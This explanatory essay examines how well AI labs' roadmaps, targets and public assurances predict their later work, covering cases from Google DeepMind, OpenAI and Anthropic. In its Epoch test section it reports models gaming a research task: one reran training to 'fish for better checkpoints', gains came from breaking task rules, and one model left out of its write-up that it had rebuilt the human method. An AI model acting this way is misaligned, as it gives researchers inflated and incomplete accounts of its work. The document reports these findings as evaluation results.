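# How well an AI organisation's stated plans predict its future AI work

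## What a stated plan is and what outsiders want it to predict

A stated plan is any public statement by an organisation of what AI work it intends to do, whether or not it gives a date. Companies publish roadmaps, give investors spending figures and promise safeguards for dangerous models, while government programmes set goals with dates. Staff often add their own accounts in interviews and private conversations. Forecasters, regulators and investors rely on these plans and accounts because they can't see most of the work. They want to know what the organisation will build, when, at what scale and within what limits. Some statements help a great deal with those questions and others hardly at all, and two statements from the same organisation can support different forecasts.

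Google provided an example in autumn 2026, when its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had begun to release Gemini 4, a family of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. In October, Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on the first model of the family. One finding is headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the next is that AI has taken over some components of the research while humans remain involved. On 29 November, the laboratory's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave an interview to the Financial Times. According to Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, he credited the recent leap in capability and the faster pace of releases to self-improvement, meaning AI systems helping to develop AI systems.

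A forecaster who had read only the report would expect the next Gemini to arrive at about the old pace, while one who had read only the interview would expect the gaps between models to keep shrinking. The second forecaster could cite as evidence the four Gemini 4 models that Google launched between 13 October and 18 November.

The two statements don't flatly contradict each other. "Significant end-to-end acceleration" is a high bar, and a laboratory could fall short of it while AI still helped noticeably. The statements were also made some weeks apart. The coding figures give some support to both. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites the safety report as saying that AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. Radar Digital's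 *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) describes a podcast of 19 November in which Kavukcuoglu revealed that AI agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Geminis, but acknowledged that a full cycle of self-improvement is still far off. Google has not disclosed how large that part is, or how much of the recent gain came from automated research. In the Financial Times interview, Kavukcuoglu also gave another explanation for the gain, which was that investments the laboratory had chosen six or seven months earlier were now producing results one by one.

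### Kinds of statement

A roadmap lists planned work in order, with or without dates. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted one that named two upcoming models, GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5, and explained how they would differ. An annual plan covers a single budget year, so it usually describes work that already has funding and staff. Spending guidance is only the amount a company tells investors it expects to spend, such as the roughly $205 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to put into AI infrastructure in 2026.

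A target is a result the organisation says it aims to reach by a given date, without promising it. A commitment is a statement that the organisation will or will not do something, which it presents as binding on itself. The two are easy to confuse, partly because companies publish them side by side. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a safety framework (a policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the developer will apply), currently *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, most of them dated. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute for AI governance, distinguishes between them. The policy commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months, so a late report would break a commitment. The roadmap goals are "no hard commitments", so a late one would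 be a missed target, although the company accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

Roadmaps also tend to contain forecasts, which are not plans. In its roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that work on AI. Because this is a belief about what may happen, it should not count as a broken promise if it has not happened by the end of 2027.

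An assurance is what a person inside the organisation tells outsiders about its work or intentions, other than in its formal documents. Kavukcuoglu's interview is one example. Another is what half a dozen current and former Google DeepMind employees told Axios for *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), in which they blamed poor morale for delayed models that July. A chief executive and a disgruntled engineer can both be insiders, meaning people with access to unpublished models, results or decisions, but they have very different reasons for talking.

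### How a frontier model comes about, and what shows from outside

AI development has roughly four stages. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network a very large amount of data and adjust it until it predicts that data well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually add curated examples of good answers around this point. Then staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Finally, developers release the model, often in steps. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that Google gave the model to cybersecurity defenders before anyone else.

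Only the last of these is public. Outsiders can watch data centres being built, but can't see what runs in them. Companies later publish little detail about training. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the fact sheet for a 2025 model, describes the pretraining data as a large and diverse collection of web documents, code, images, audio and video, a description that would fit almost any competitor's model.

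Testing is a mixed case because outsiders eventually learn a lot about it, but late. The Argon report covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control, with separate parts on outside testing and on whether the model notices that it is being evaluated. Until such a report appears, outsiders have only the developer's word that it tested the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) later found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety document known as a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the tests had taken place before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Fortune still described the card as missing.

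A plan can refer to a model at any of the four stages, and organisations rarely say which. A plan for a model that has finished training can fail in far fewer ways than a plan for one whose training has not started.

### Five things a plan may predict

Outsiders want a plan to predict five things: the direction of the research, the date a result will arrive, the level of capability it will reach, the scale of resources the organisation will spend, and the organisation's restraint, meaning what it will not build or release. A plan that predicts one of these well can still be useless for predicting another.

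Altman's roadmap was specific about direction. He said GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering, and GPT-5 would merge the company's reasoning models with its GPT series. He gave little information about dates. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI’s much-anticipated GPT-5*, reports that Altman put the two models "weeks/months" away. He said only that the combined systems would be useful for a very wide range of tasks, a claim about capability that nobody could check. Alphabet's spending figure, by contrast, gives the scale of resources but not which models the money will produce or how good they will be.

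Stated release timing can be very reliable at short range. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced on 30 September that the model was "rolling out soon", and on 13 October Kavukcuoglu opened it to everyone in a second post under the same short title. But Google already had a finished model by then. A few months earlier, its unfinished flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was running months behind, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios. A forecast can also be reliable because it is vague. FutureSearch, which publishes AI forecasts, gave Gemini 4 or a direct successor roughly a 90% chance of general release by the end of 2027. The release came more than a year before that deadline, so the forecast was right, but it was little help to anyone who needed to know the release date to within a few months.

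The level of capability seems to be the hardest of the five for outsiders to predict, with or without a stated plan. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at what was visible from outside Google DeepMind, including departures from the reinforcement learning teams, poor allocation of computing power and a change of leader. *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* concluded that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". By November, Morris reports, Google's researchers had retaken the lead in AI rankings and wanted the article withdrawn. If Kavukcuoglu's account of the timing is right, the laboratory had made the decisive investments around April or May, before SemiAnalysis wrote, and Google had not published enough by August for a well-informed observer to detect them. That account calls for a little caution, since a laboratory that had regained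 the lead would credit its own early investments whether or not they were decisive.

Promises of restraint are harder to check than promises to release a model, because a decision not to build or release something usually leaves no trace. Such a promise also goes untested until it conflicts with a release the organisation wants to make. In its September 2023 framework, Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for more capable systems. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises when it released Claude 4 Opus in 2025. Whether that would be a breach or an ordinary revision depends on how binding the promise was.

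### Revealing an intention and constraining a choice

A stated plan can carry information in two ways. It may reveal what the organisation already intended to do, or it may constrain later choices, because a public statement makes it harder to do something else. If the organisation would have acted the same way without stating the plan, the plan only revealed an existing intention.

Anthropic says its roadmap serves both functions. It wants the public goals to act as a "forcing function" on departments that must coordinate, and it wants to share its thinking with other developers, policymakers and customers. The company also keeps a log of changes, which allows a rough check.

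Judging by the log, the constraint appears real but fairly loose. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the first deadline for its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September because it preferred to work on hardening its systems more broadly. In October it judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal, but admitted that it had put other work ahead of the matching physical security controls. It finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards more than two months before the target date of 1 January 2027. It retired a goal on alignment (making models behave as intended), partly because one of its checks was producing no new findings. It declined to set a new dated goal on data retention, reasoning that internal processes would move the work forward well enough without one.

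That last entry implies that the company itself expects publication to add force to its goals in some cases and not in others. Readers can't tell from the log which goals the company would have pursued without announcing them. It might meet a target on time because it firmly intended to anyway, or because the deadline kept it from giving up. Full-time employees and the board receive the roadmap without redactions, so the document could well constrain the staff more than it informs the public.

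The distinction matters most when circumstances change. A revealed intention is a poor guide once the reasons behind it no longer hold, whereas a constraint is valuable because it should outlast those reasons. Knowing an organisation's intentions may therefore be enough to forecast its research direction, but not whether it will show restraint when it would rather not hold back. Readers took Anthropic's earlier policy to be a constraint that would hold in that situation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the staff member who led the policy's rewriting acknowledges that it was easy to see it as "binding ourselves to the mast", with a duty to pause development alone if necessary, and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

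### How much an announcement should move a forecast

Suppose 100 organisations could build some system X, and 20 of them will. Of those 20, 16 (80%) announce that they plan to build it. So do 32 (40%) of the other 80, some of which later change their minds or fail, while others just wanted the publicity. Of the 48 organisations that announce X, 16 will build it, so an announcement raises the chance that an organisation will build X from one in five to one in three.

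The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of that evidence. It is how much more probable a statement is if the thing it announces will happen than if it will not, here 80% divided by 40%, or 2. The ratio multiplies the odds, meaning the chance that something happens against the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the announcement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Before the announcement, the odds that an organisation would build X were 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The announcement doubles them to 16 to 32, or 1 to 2. If only 2 in 100 organisations were going to build X, the same announcement would raise the chance to only about 4%. Silence lowers the chance from 20% to about 8%, because the organisations that announce nothing include 4 builders and 48 non-builders.

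The base rate is how often similar plans or predictions came true in the past. In the example it is 16 out of 48, or one third. A forecaster who has a record like that should start from it and not adjust the odds for the announcement. The record consists of announced plans, so it already reflects whatever evidence an announcement provides, and doubling the odds again would count that evidence twice.

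On this view, a statement is strong evidence if organisations rarely make it when it is false. Cheap talk, which an organisation loses nothing by making or going back on, tends towards a ratio of 1. The ratio can be much higher for a costly signal, which an organisation would lose a lot by sending if it didn't mean it.

Kavukcuoglu's remark about self-improvement probably sits near the low end. The month before, Alphabet had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day after investors balked at its spending plan, so the head of its AI laboratory would have had reason to say research was speeding up whether or not it was. If one guesses that such a person would say so 90% of the time when AI had greatly accelerated the research and 60% of the time when it hadn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, enough to raise a 20% belief to about 27%. The share of code that AI writes is also weak evidence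 of whether AI has greatly accelerated research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop that the Washington research centre held in July 2025, found that some observers saw AI's growing part in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

The safety report's finding looks somewhat stronger, though a company may prefer to find little acceleration in AI research, since that is one of the risks such a report exists to assess. The 88% figure is perhaps the most useful number here, because a laboratory whose AI was doing the research largely by itself would be unlikely to report that figure.

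## Two published AI targets and how they were graded

Before a forecaster can calculate a base rate, someone has to decide which past plans came true, and this is often harder than the arithmetic. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced results for targets with set dates that they had published months earlier. Both companies graded themselves, and in both cases a different grader or a slightly different reading of the target could have changed the result.

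### How to score a plan

Resolution criteria are rules, set in advance, for deciding whether a prediction came true or a target was met. Good criteria specify the result, the deadline, the evidence that will count and who will judge it. The target "We will release the model to all customers by 30 June" nearly meets this standard, since almost anyone could check it. "We will have a highly capable assistant by June" is too vague, because two honest graders could try the same assistant and disagree about whether it is highly capable.

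A plan is a hit if the organisation achieved the whole result on time, and partial if it achieved some of the result or achieved it slightly late. Anything less is a miss. Most arguments are about partial results, because graders can count them as hits or misses depending on their opinion of the organisation.

Organisations also change goals before they are due. If a company sets a goal for June, postpones it in May to September and finishes in September, it has met the revised date but missed the original. A fair record should keep both dates, because the original is the one that matters to anyone who planned around June. It should also keep the original wording, because a company can turn a likely miss into a hit by narrowing the goal without changing the date.

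The slip ratio is the time a project took divided by the time its plan allowed, so it distinguishes a delay of a day from a delay of a year. A project that took 15 months against a plan of 10 has a ratio of 1.5, and one that finished early has a ratio below 1. Outsiders usually have to count from the day of the announcement. If the work began earlier, the true ratio is closer to 1 than the one they calculate.

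None of these measures takes account of how confident the organisation was. The logarithmic score does, using the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

score in bits = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

A perfect score is 0, and each bit below that means the forecaster gave half as much probability to what happened. A forecaster who gives a release an 80% chance scores −0.32 if it happens and −2.32 if it doesn't. Saying 50% scores −1 either way, so an average above −1 is better than always saying 50%. Exaggeration lowers the expected score. If 70% is the right figure, a forecaster who says so can expect to average about −0.88, while one who says 90% can expect about −1.10. The difference in score between a forecast that uses the plan and one that uses only the base rate measures how much the plan added to what outsiders already knew.

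### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced its target on 28 October 2025 in a livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said it was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026, which would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using significant computing power, and for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Sam Altman repeated the goal but called it only "plausible", and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he later wrote on X that the company aimed to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and warned, "We may totally fail at this goal".

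The warnings were candid, but they gave no probability, so the target can't be scored in bits. A hit would score −0.32 bits if "plausible" meant 80% and −1.74 bits if it meant 30%. A company that gives no probability can take credit for a hit and point to its warnings after a miss.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had reached its research intern goal, based on its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined a research intern as an AI system that does well-defined research work "under human direction". The work could include jobs that would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

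OpenAI had fixed only part of that definition in advance. The "few days" element was public about six months before the deadline. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in March 2026 about delegating tasks "that would take a person a few days". In April, the host of the podcast *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026) asked him how he would know that OpenAI had met the target. Pachocki replied that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work "mostly autonomously" and in how specific its instructions have to be. He expected a system that year that could take a particular technical idea and carry it out, but not one that someone could simply tell to improve a model or solve alignment.

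OpenAI didn't invent the September definition after the fact, but the emphasis had changed. In October 2025 the intern was supposed to speed up OpenAI's researchers and use a great deal of computing power. In April 2026 it was supposed to work mostly by itself, and by September it worked "under human direction". The September definition has no GPU count. OpenAI never published a required success rate, a limit on how much help the intern could have, or the name of anyone outside the company who would check the result. It's hard to think of a result in September 2026, short of a complete stall in AI progress, that would have forced OpenAI to announce that it had missed its target.

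The figures OpenAI published with the claim are still informative. As of mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. Before June, that ratio was below one. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by usage was running more than $600 of agent work a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since then.

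The 3.1 figure is easy to misread. Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* notes that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics", but opens by describing the figure as three days of research output. OpenAI measured running time, which includes time that agents spend on work that fails. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully describes the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. OpenAI cautions that overall progress likely won't keep pace with such metrics.

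The success figures are closer to what the target was about. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition also covers longer tasks, of up to a few days, and OpenAI acknowledges that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. That steering is just "human direction" under the September wording, but it could count against the claim under Pachocki's April wording, depending on how much help a system can get and still be working mostly autonomously.

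The deadline is also ambiguous. If "by September" meant the end of the month, OpenAI declared success after 313 of the 337 days it had allowed itself, a slip ratio of 0.93. If it meant 1 September, the ratio is 1.02. The difference matters little here, but a strict grader would have to choose one reading.

### Two outside tests

Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's internal tasks, but they have tested whether AI agents can do AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional credit for GPUs to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then graded the agent's work as conference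 reviewers would.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours based on small, weak experiments. They used less than half of their usage budget. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and kept going in the same direction.

The agents did complete all of the engineering. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The humans stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

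Twelve of the coauthors had made predictions beforehand. Their median forecast gave a 30% chance of a weak accept or better, and therefore a 70% chance of the rejection that followed, which scores −0.51 bits. They also gave a 60% chance that the agents would at least produce some findings of interest to the original authors, which happened, for a score of −0.74 bits. Both scores are better than the −1 bit that a 50% forecast would get. On the engineering, though, nine of the eleven who answered wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

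*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a different kind of test, run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique that would match one that humans had recently developed and neither model had seen. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

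On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% once Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains obtained by breaking the task's rules. Fable 5's technique did not improve results. Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A researcher who delegated work to either model would therefore have had to check all of it.

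Neither test closely matches OpenAI's claim. Coming up with a publishable idea or a new training method is nearer to the automated researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028 than to a well-defined task for an intern. Pachocki had said in April that he didn't expect that level of ability in 2026. The engineering result from Kirgis and colleagues supports OpenAI's claim, since it shows agents doing several days of technical work with very little help.

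A follow-up by Epoch is more awkward for OpenAI. Epoch tested newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training, and gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of the models matched the original score, even though implementing a published method is about as well defined as a research task gets. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the human method, but didn't mention this in its write-up. OpenAI had begun releasing that model days before it declared the target met.

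Both tests are small. Epoch compared against a single human method, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers. Their graders had answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the submissions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, they found nearly all the same failures, so a poor choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them. They also point out that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving well-specified numbers, an intern that can't come up with good ideas might still be very useful.

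A test of ordinary office and research work points in a similar direction. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That doesn't refute OpenAI, which promised an intern, but it gives some idea of how large the gap between an intern and an employee is.

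OpenAI probably met the target under its September definition. Under Pachocki's April description, the grade is debatable. His original wording depended on how much agents speed up research, so it can't be graded properly from the published figures. OpenAI reports only that many of its staff have the impression that the effect is meaningful. A forecaster who took the target at face value in October 2025 would have been about right on the kind of work agents would be doing a year later, but could not have learned from it how much human help the agents would still need.

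### Anthropic's roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is easier to grade because every goal in its first version had a date, some had a test, and the company keeps the original wording in its *Previous goals* archive. The table covers the eight goals Anthropic set on 19 February 2026. It gives the company's stated confidence only for closed goals, because it is too early to tell whether that confidence was justified for open ones.

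| Goal | Target date | Confidence | Later changes | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for data retention: write an internal report, then decide on new goals | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Met early. Report finished 29 March; no new goal followed |
| "Moonshot" security research: choose and begin one to three projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Next step for one project postponed from 15 May to 30 September | Met within a day. Two projects under way by 2 April |
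| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None given | None | Met within days. Anthropic declared it fulfilled on 8 July |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution: check training and behaviour against Anthropic's published principles for Claude | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Narrowed on 10 July | Retired on 19 October, partly achieved |
| World-class internal red-teaming: find ways past Anthropic's own safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Met early, on 6 October |
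| Fully automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | – | None | Pending |
| "Eyes on everything": monitor internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | – | None | Pending |
| Leveling up across the board: harden security | 1 July 2027 | – | Widened on 19 October | Pending |

The red-teaming goal had the clearest criteria. Anthropic promised an internal method at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It then compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. The system beat the humans in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. Most graders would say Anthropic met the goal, though a very strict one might object that the reported comparison covers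 only biological weapons.

The policy goal was much vaguer. Anthropic had promised "a set of ambitious policy proposals", and it decided for itself that its Advanced AI Framework was ambitious enough. The opening paragraph of the data retention goal said Anthropic would set new goals based on the report, but the details allowed it to announce within six weeks that it wouldn't. Anthropic announced that it would not set new goals several days before that deadline.

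One of the goals Anthropic added in October goes further in this direction. By 15 January 2027, the company aims to publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to, so it can miss the target only by publishing neither.

The July change to the Constitution goal, which Anthropic describes as a clarification, narrowed the company's promise. Before the change, Anthropic had to update the public document within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Afterwards, the 90 days ran from the deployment of a model trained on the new version, which could be considerably later.

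The hit rate depends heavily on the grading rule. Four of the eight goals have passed their target dates. A strict rule counts a goal only if the record shows that Anthropic completed it, as first worded, by the original date. Only the data retention report qualifies, for a rate of one in four, and a grader who insisted on the new goals in its opening paragraph would count none. A lenient rule that accepts Anthropic's own judgement and a delay of up to two weeks adds the moonshot and policy goals, for three in four. Anthropic wrote that it had finished both of these "by" the later date, so it may have been on time.

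Including the red-teaming goal, which was completed early, would raise the rates to two in five and four in five. But it would also bias them in the company's favour, because two other goals with the same January deadline are open and could still be missed.

A revised deadline can hide a long delay, as it did with the follow-on goal for the moonshot projects. On 2 April Anthropic gave itself 43 days to inventory what it would need to work under extreme security, with an analysis of costs and timelines. It took 181 days. The slip ratio is 4.2 against the original date and 1.0 against the revised one. For part of the summer a reader could have used a third date, because Anthropic had mistakenly listed the revised deadline as 15 September and only corrected it to 30 September in late July.

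Anthropic's claim to have broadly achieved the goal rested partly on working prototypes, which the goal hadn't required. The other project, a way to prove which model had produced a given output, also finished by its date. Anthropic now calls it "inference verification" because "provable inference" suggested a narrower approach than it thinks necessary. A grader who took "provably" literally might require a proof before counting the goal as met.

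The stated confidence separated the outcomes slightly under the lenient rule and not at all under the strict one. Under the lenient rule, both high-confidence goals were hits, while of the two goals with moderate confidence in at least some parts, one was finished early and the other was retired. Under the strict rule, each group had one hit and one miss. The high-confidence goals were also much easier, since Anthropic had only to write a report and start some projects within six weeks. The others involved research and ran for seven to ten months, so an outsider could have ranked the goals in much the same way from the dates alone.

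Anthropic seems to have been more confident about the part of the Constitution goal where it later fell short than about the rest. It had high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that didn't rely on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and moderate confidence in the parts that did. Interpretability evidence went on to feature in all its recent safety documents, but Anthropic tested its own arguments that its models are aligned less extensively than it had intended.

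Calculating a logarithmic score requires guessing which probabilities the confidence words stood for. If "high" means 90%, "moderate" means 65%, and the Constitution goal counts as moderate, the four closed goals with a stated confidence average −0.61 bits under the lenient rule and −1.40 under the strict rule. A coin flip would score −1, so the forecasts were clearly better than chance under the lenient rule and clearly worse under the strict one. The moonshot goal, which Anthropic logged as complete one day after its deadline, accounts for the whole difference. Reading "high" as 80% improves the strict average only to −1.20.

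These rates come from too few results to give a reliable base rate for Anthropic, let alone for other companies. Anthropic also graded every goal itself and redacts parts of the public roadmap, so outsiders can't always check the details. This will matter most for the security goal due in July 2027. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and that phrase is vague enough that a borderline result could be graded either way.

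Outsiders would also learn little about Anthropic's coming models from a good record on these goals, which concern safeguards, monitoring and policy. A good record wouldn't show whether Anthropic would hold back a product, as its since-dropped pause commitment seemed to require, and no reader could have worked out from the goals when Fable 5.2 would arrive or what it could do. The closest thing to a hint came in October, when Anthropic widened the security goal to cover the physical security of data centres. It explained that this mattered more as its own data-centre construction picked up, which gives outsiders some idea of the scale it is preparing for.

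## How research direction departs from the plan

Research organisations often no longer want a planned result by its target date, although grading the target assumes that they do. A laboratory chooses a method because it expects the method to work, then runs experiments partly to find out whether it does. If the results are poor, or another method does better, competent researchers switch. An organisation that stuck to every part of its research plan for ten years would therefore probably be ignoring its own results.

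A laboratory's aims tend to last longer than its methods, partly because it can pursue one aim in several ways. Suppose it has four methods of pursuing the same aim, and each has a 70% chance of surviving each yearly review. After five years, any given method has a 17% chance of still being in use. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 52%, and the laboratory can always add a fifth. Aims also last because they are usually vague. "Build safe AI" is compatible with almost any research programme, so a laboratory can keep repeating it without committing to any particular work.

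### OpenAI's four goals of 2016

OpenAI (2016) published four technical goals in June 2016, six months after it launched as a non-profit. The goals were a way to measure progress, a household robot, an agent that understands language, and a single agent that can play many games. OpenAI warned that the details might change and said its current ideas would not be enough to reach its long-term goal.

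OpenAI planned to measure its progress with a single "living metric" of how well one agent could achieve its user's goals in games, robotics and language tasks. In December 2016 it released Universe, software that let an agent use a computer through the screen, keyboard and mouse, which came fairly close to the idea. But it soon replaced Universe with a narrower library of games, and no single metric ever guided its research. Ten years later, it based its research intern claim on task success rates and agents' running time.

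OpenAI concentrated on one complicated team game, Dota 2, instead of many games. Its system beat the world's best players one-on-one in August 2017 and the reigning world champion team in April 2019. The system could play only Dota, so OpenAI did not achieve the goal as written, but the work still changed the company's direction. According to a timeline and set of internal e-mails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, the founders learned from Dota that they needed far more computing power than they had imagined. In early 2017 they concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn any task a human can, would take billions of dollars.

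The language goal looked hard in 2016, when OpenAI wrote that nobody had promising algorithms for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. Its answer turned out to be pretraining on huge amounts of text, which produced the first GPT model in 2018, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI reached this goal most clearly, and language work became its main line of research and its business.

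OpenAI originally planned to buy a robot off the shelf and teach it basic housework. By October 2019 it had trained a robotic hand to unscramble a Rubik's Cube, using 13,000 years of accumulated experience, though the best system succeeded only 20% to 60% of the time. A year later the company gave up robotics research. Outsiders found out in July 2021, when the cofounder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. VentureBeat reported that he blamed a shortage of data. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning on data its own systems generated, but he now believed pretraining gave models "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'". He still believed in the team's approach, and said that a robotics company would probably have continued.

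Zaremba also suggested that the work might resume once video models were powerful enough to help with training, according to Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*. This was a good prediction, because OpenAI has been rebuilding the team, which grew out of a research programme on simulating the world that also absorbed the staff of the video generator Sora, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. The Decoder dates the start of the rebuilding to January 2025, while Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, dates it to 2024, the year OpenAI announced a partnership with the humanoid robot maker Figure.

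In autumn 2026 OpenAI reportedly disbanded its revived robotics team, only weeks after it appeared to be expanding the work. Huxiu's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026) counted 27 robotics vacancies on OpenAI's website on 19 September, up from 11 in May, including jobs in gear design, actuators and supply chains. On 17 October Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, reported that the company was making its own robot, which the 2016 plan had ruled out. Shao reported the team's disbanding less than four weeks later, and the booth OpenAI had registered at a robotics conference that week was empty.

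OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its main research team and its robotics hardware and applied staff into its Applied organisation, a change it describes as a way to speed up robotics. At the start of the year, its researchers had assumed the best approach was to build on video models such as Sora. Then its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, proved able to control robots directly. Cost may also have mattered, because the company was under pressure to cut heavy losses and had already dropped Sora. OpenAI still aims to show a humanoid robot in public in 2027.

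The vacancies were good evidence that OpenAI wanted to build robots, but they were little help in predicting how it would organise the work or which models would run the robots. OpenAI may also change its approach again. Huxiu noted that GPT-6 did well on coarse tasks but succeeded only 10% of the time at a puzzle that needed precise contact and force control.

### What a careful reader could have inferred in 2016

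The most useful clue was OpenAI's explanation of what the projects were for. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to develop general learning algorithms while solving these problems, and called robotics "a good testbed" for many challenges in AI. An organisation that values a project as a testbed will drop it for a better one. Readers could have inferred that OpenAI would keep looking for general methods and try them on several kinds of task, but might drop any single project.

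The same reader could hardly have predicted that language would become OpenAI's main line of research. Someone who gave each of the four goals an equal chance would have scored −2 bits. Someone who read the plan more closely, noticed how pessimistic OpenAI was about language algorithms, and lowered the chance of language to 10% would have done worse, scoring −3.3 bits.

Access to OpenAI's private plans wouldn't have helped much in predicting its later work. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, sent Musk an update that described self-play, in which agents improve by competing with each other, as a key path to AGI. The update's main item on language concerned agents that invented their own. A month later he wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots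 should be convincing. By July 2020 only the chatbots were arguably close, and three months later OpenAI gave up on robotics. The company had no hidden plan to commit to language models, because its leaders had not yet run the experiments that would persuade them to.

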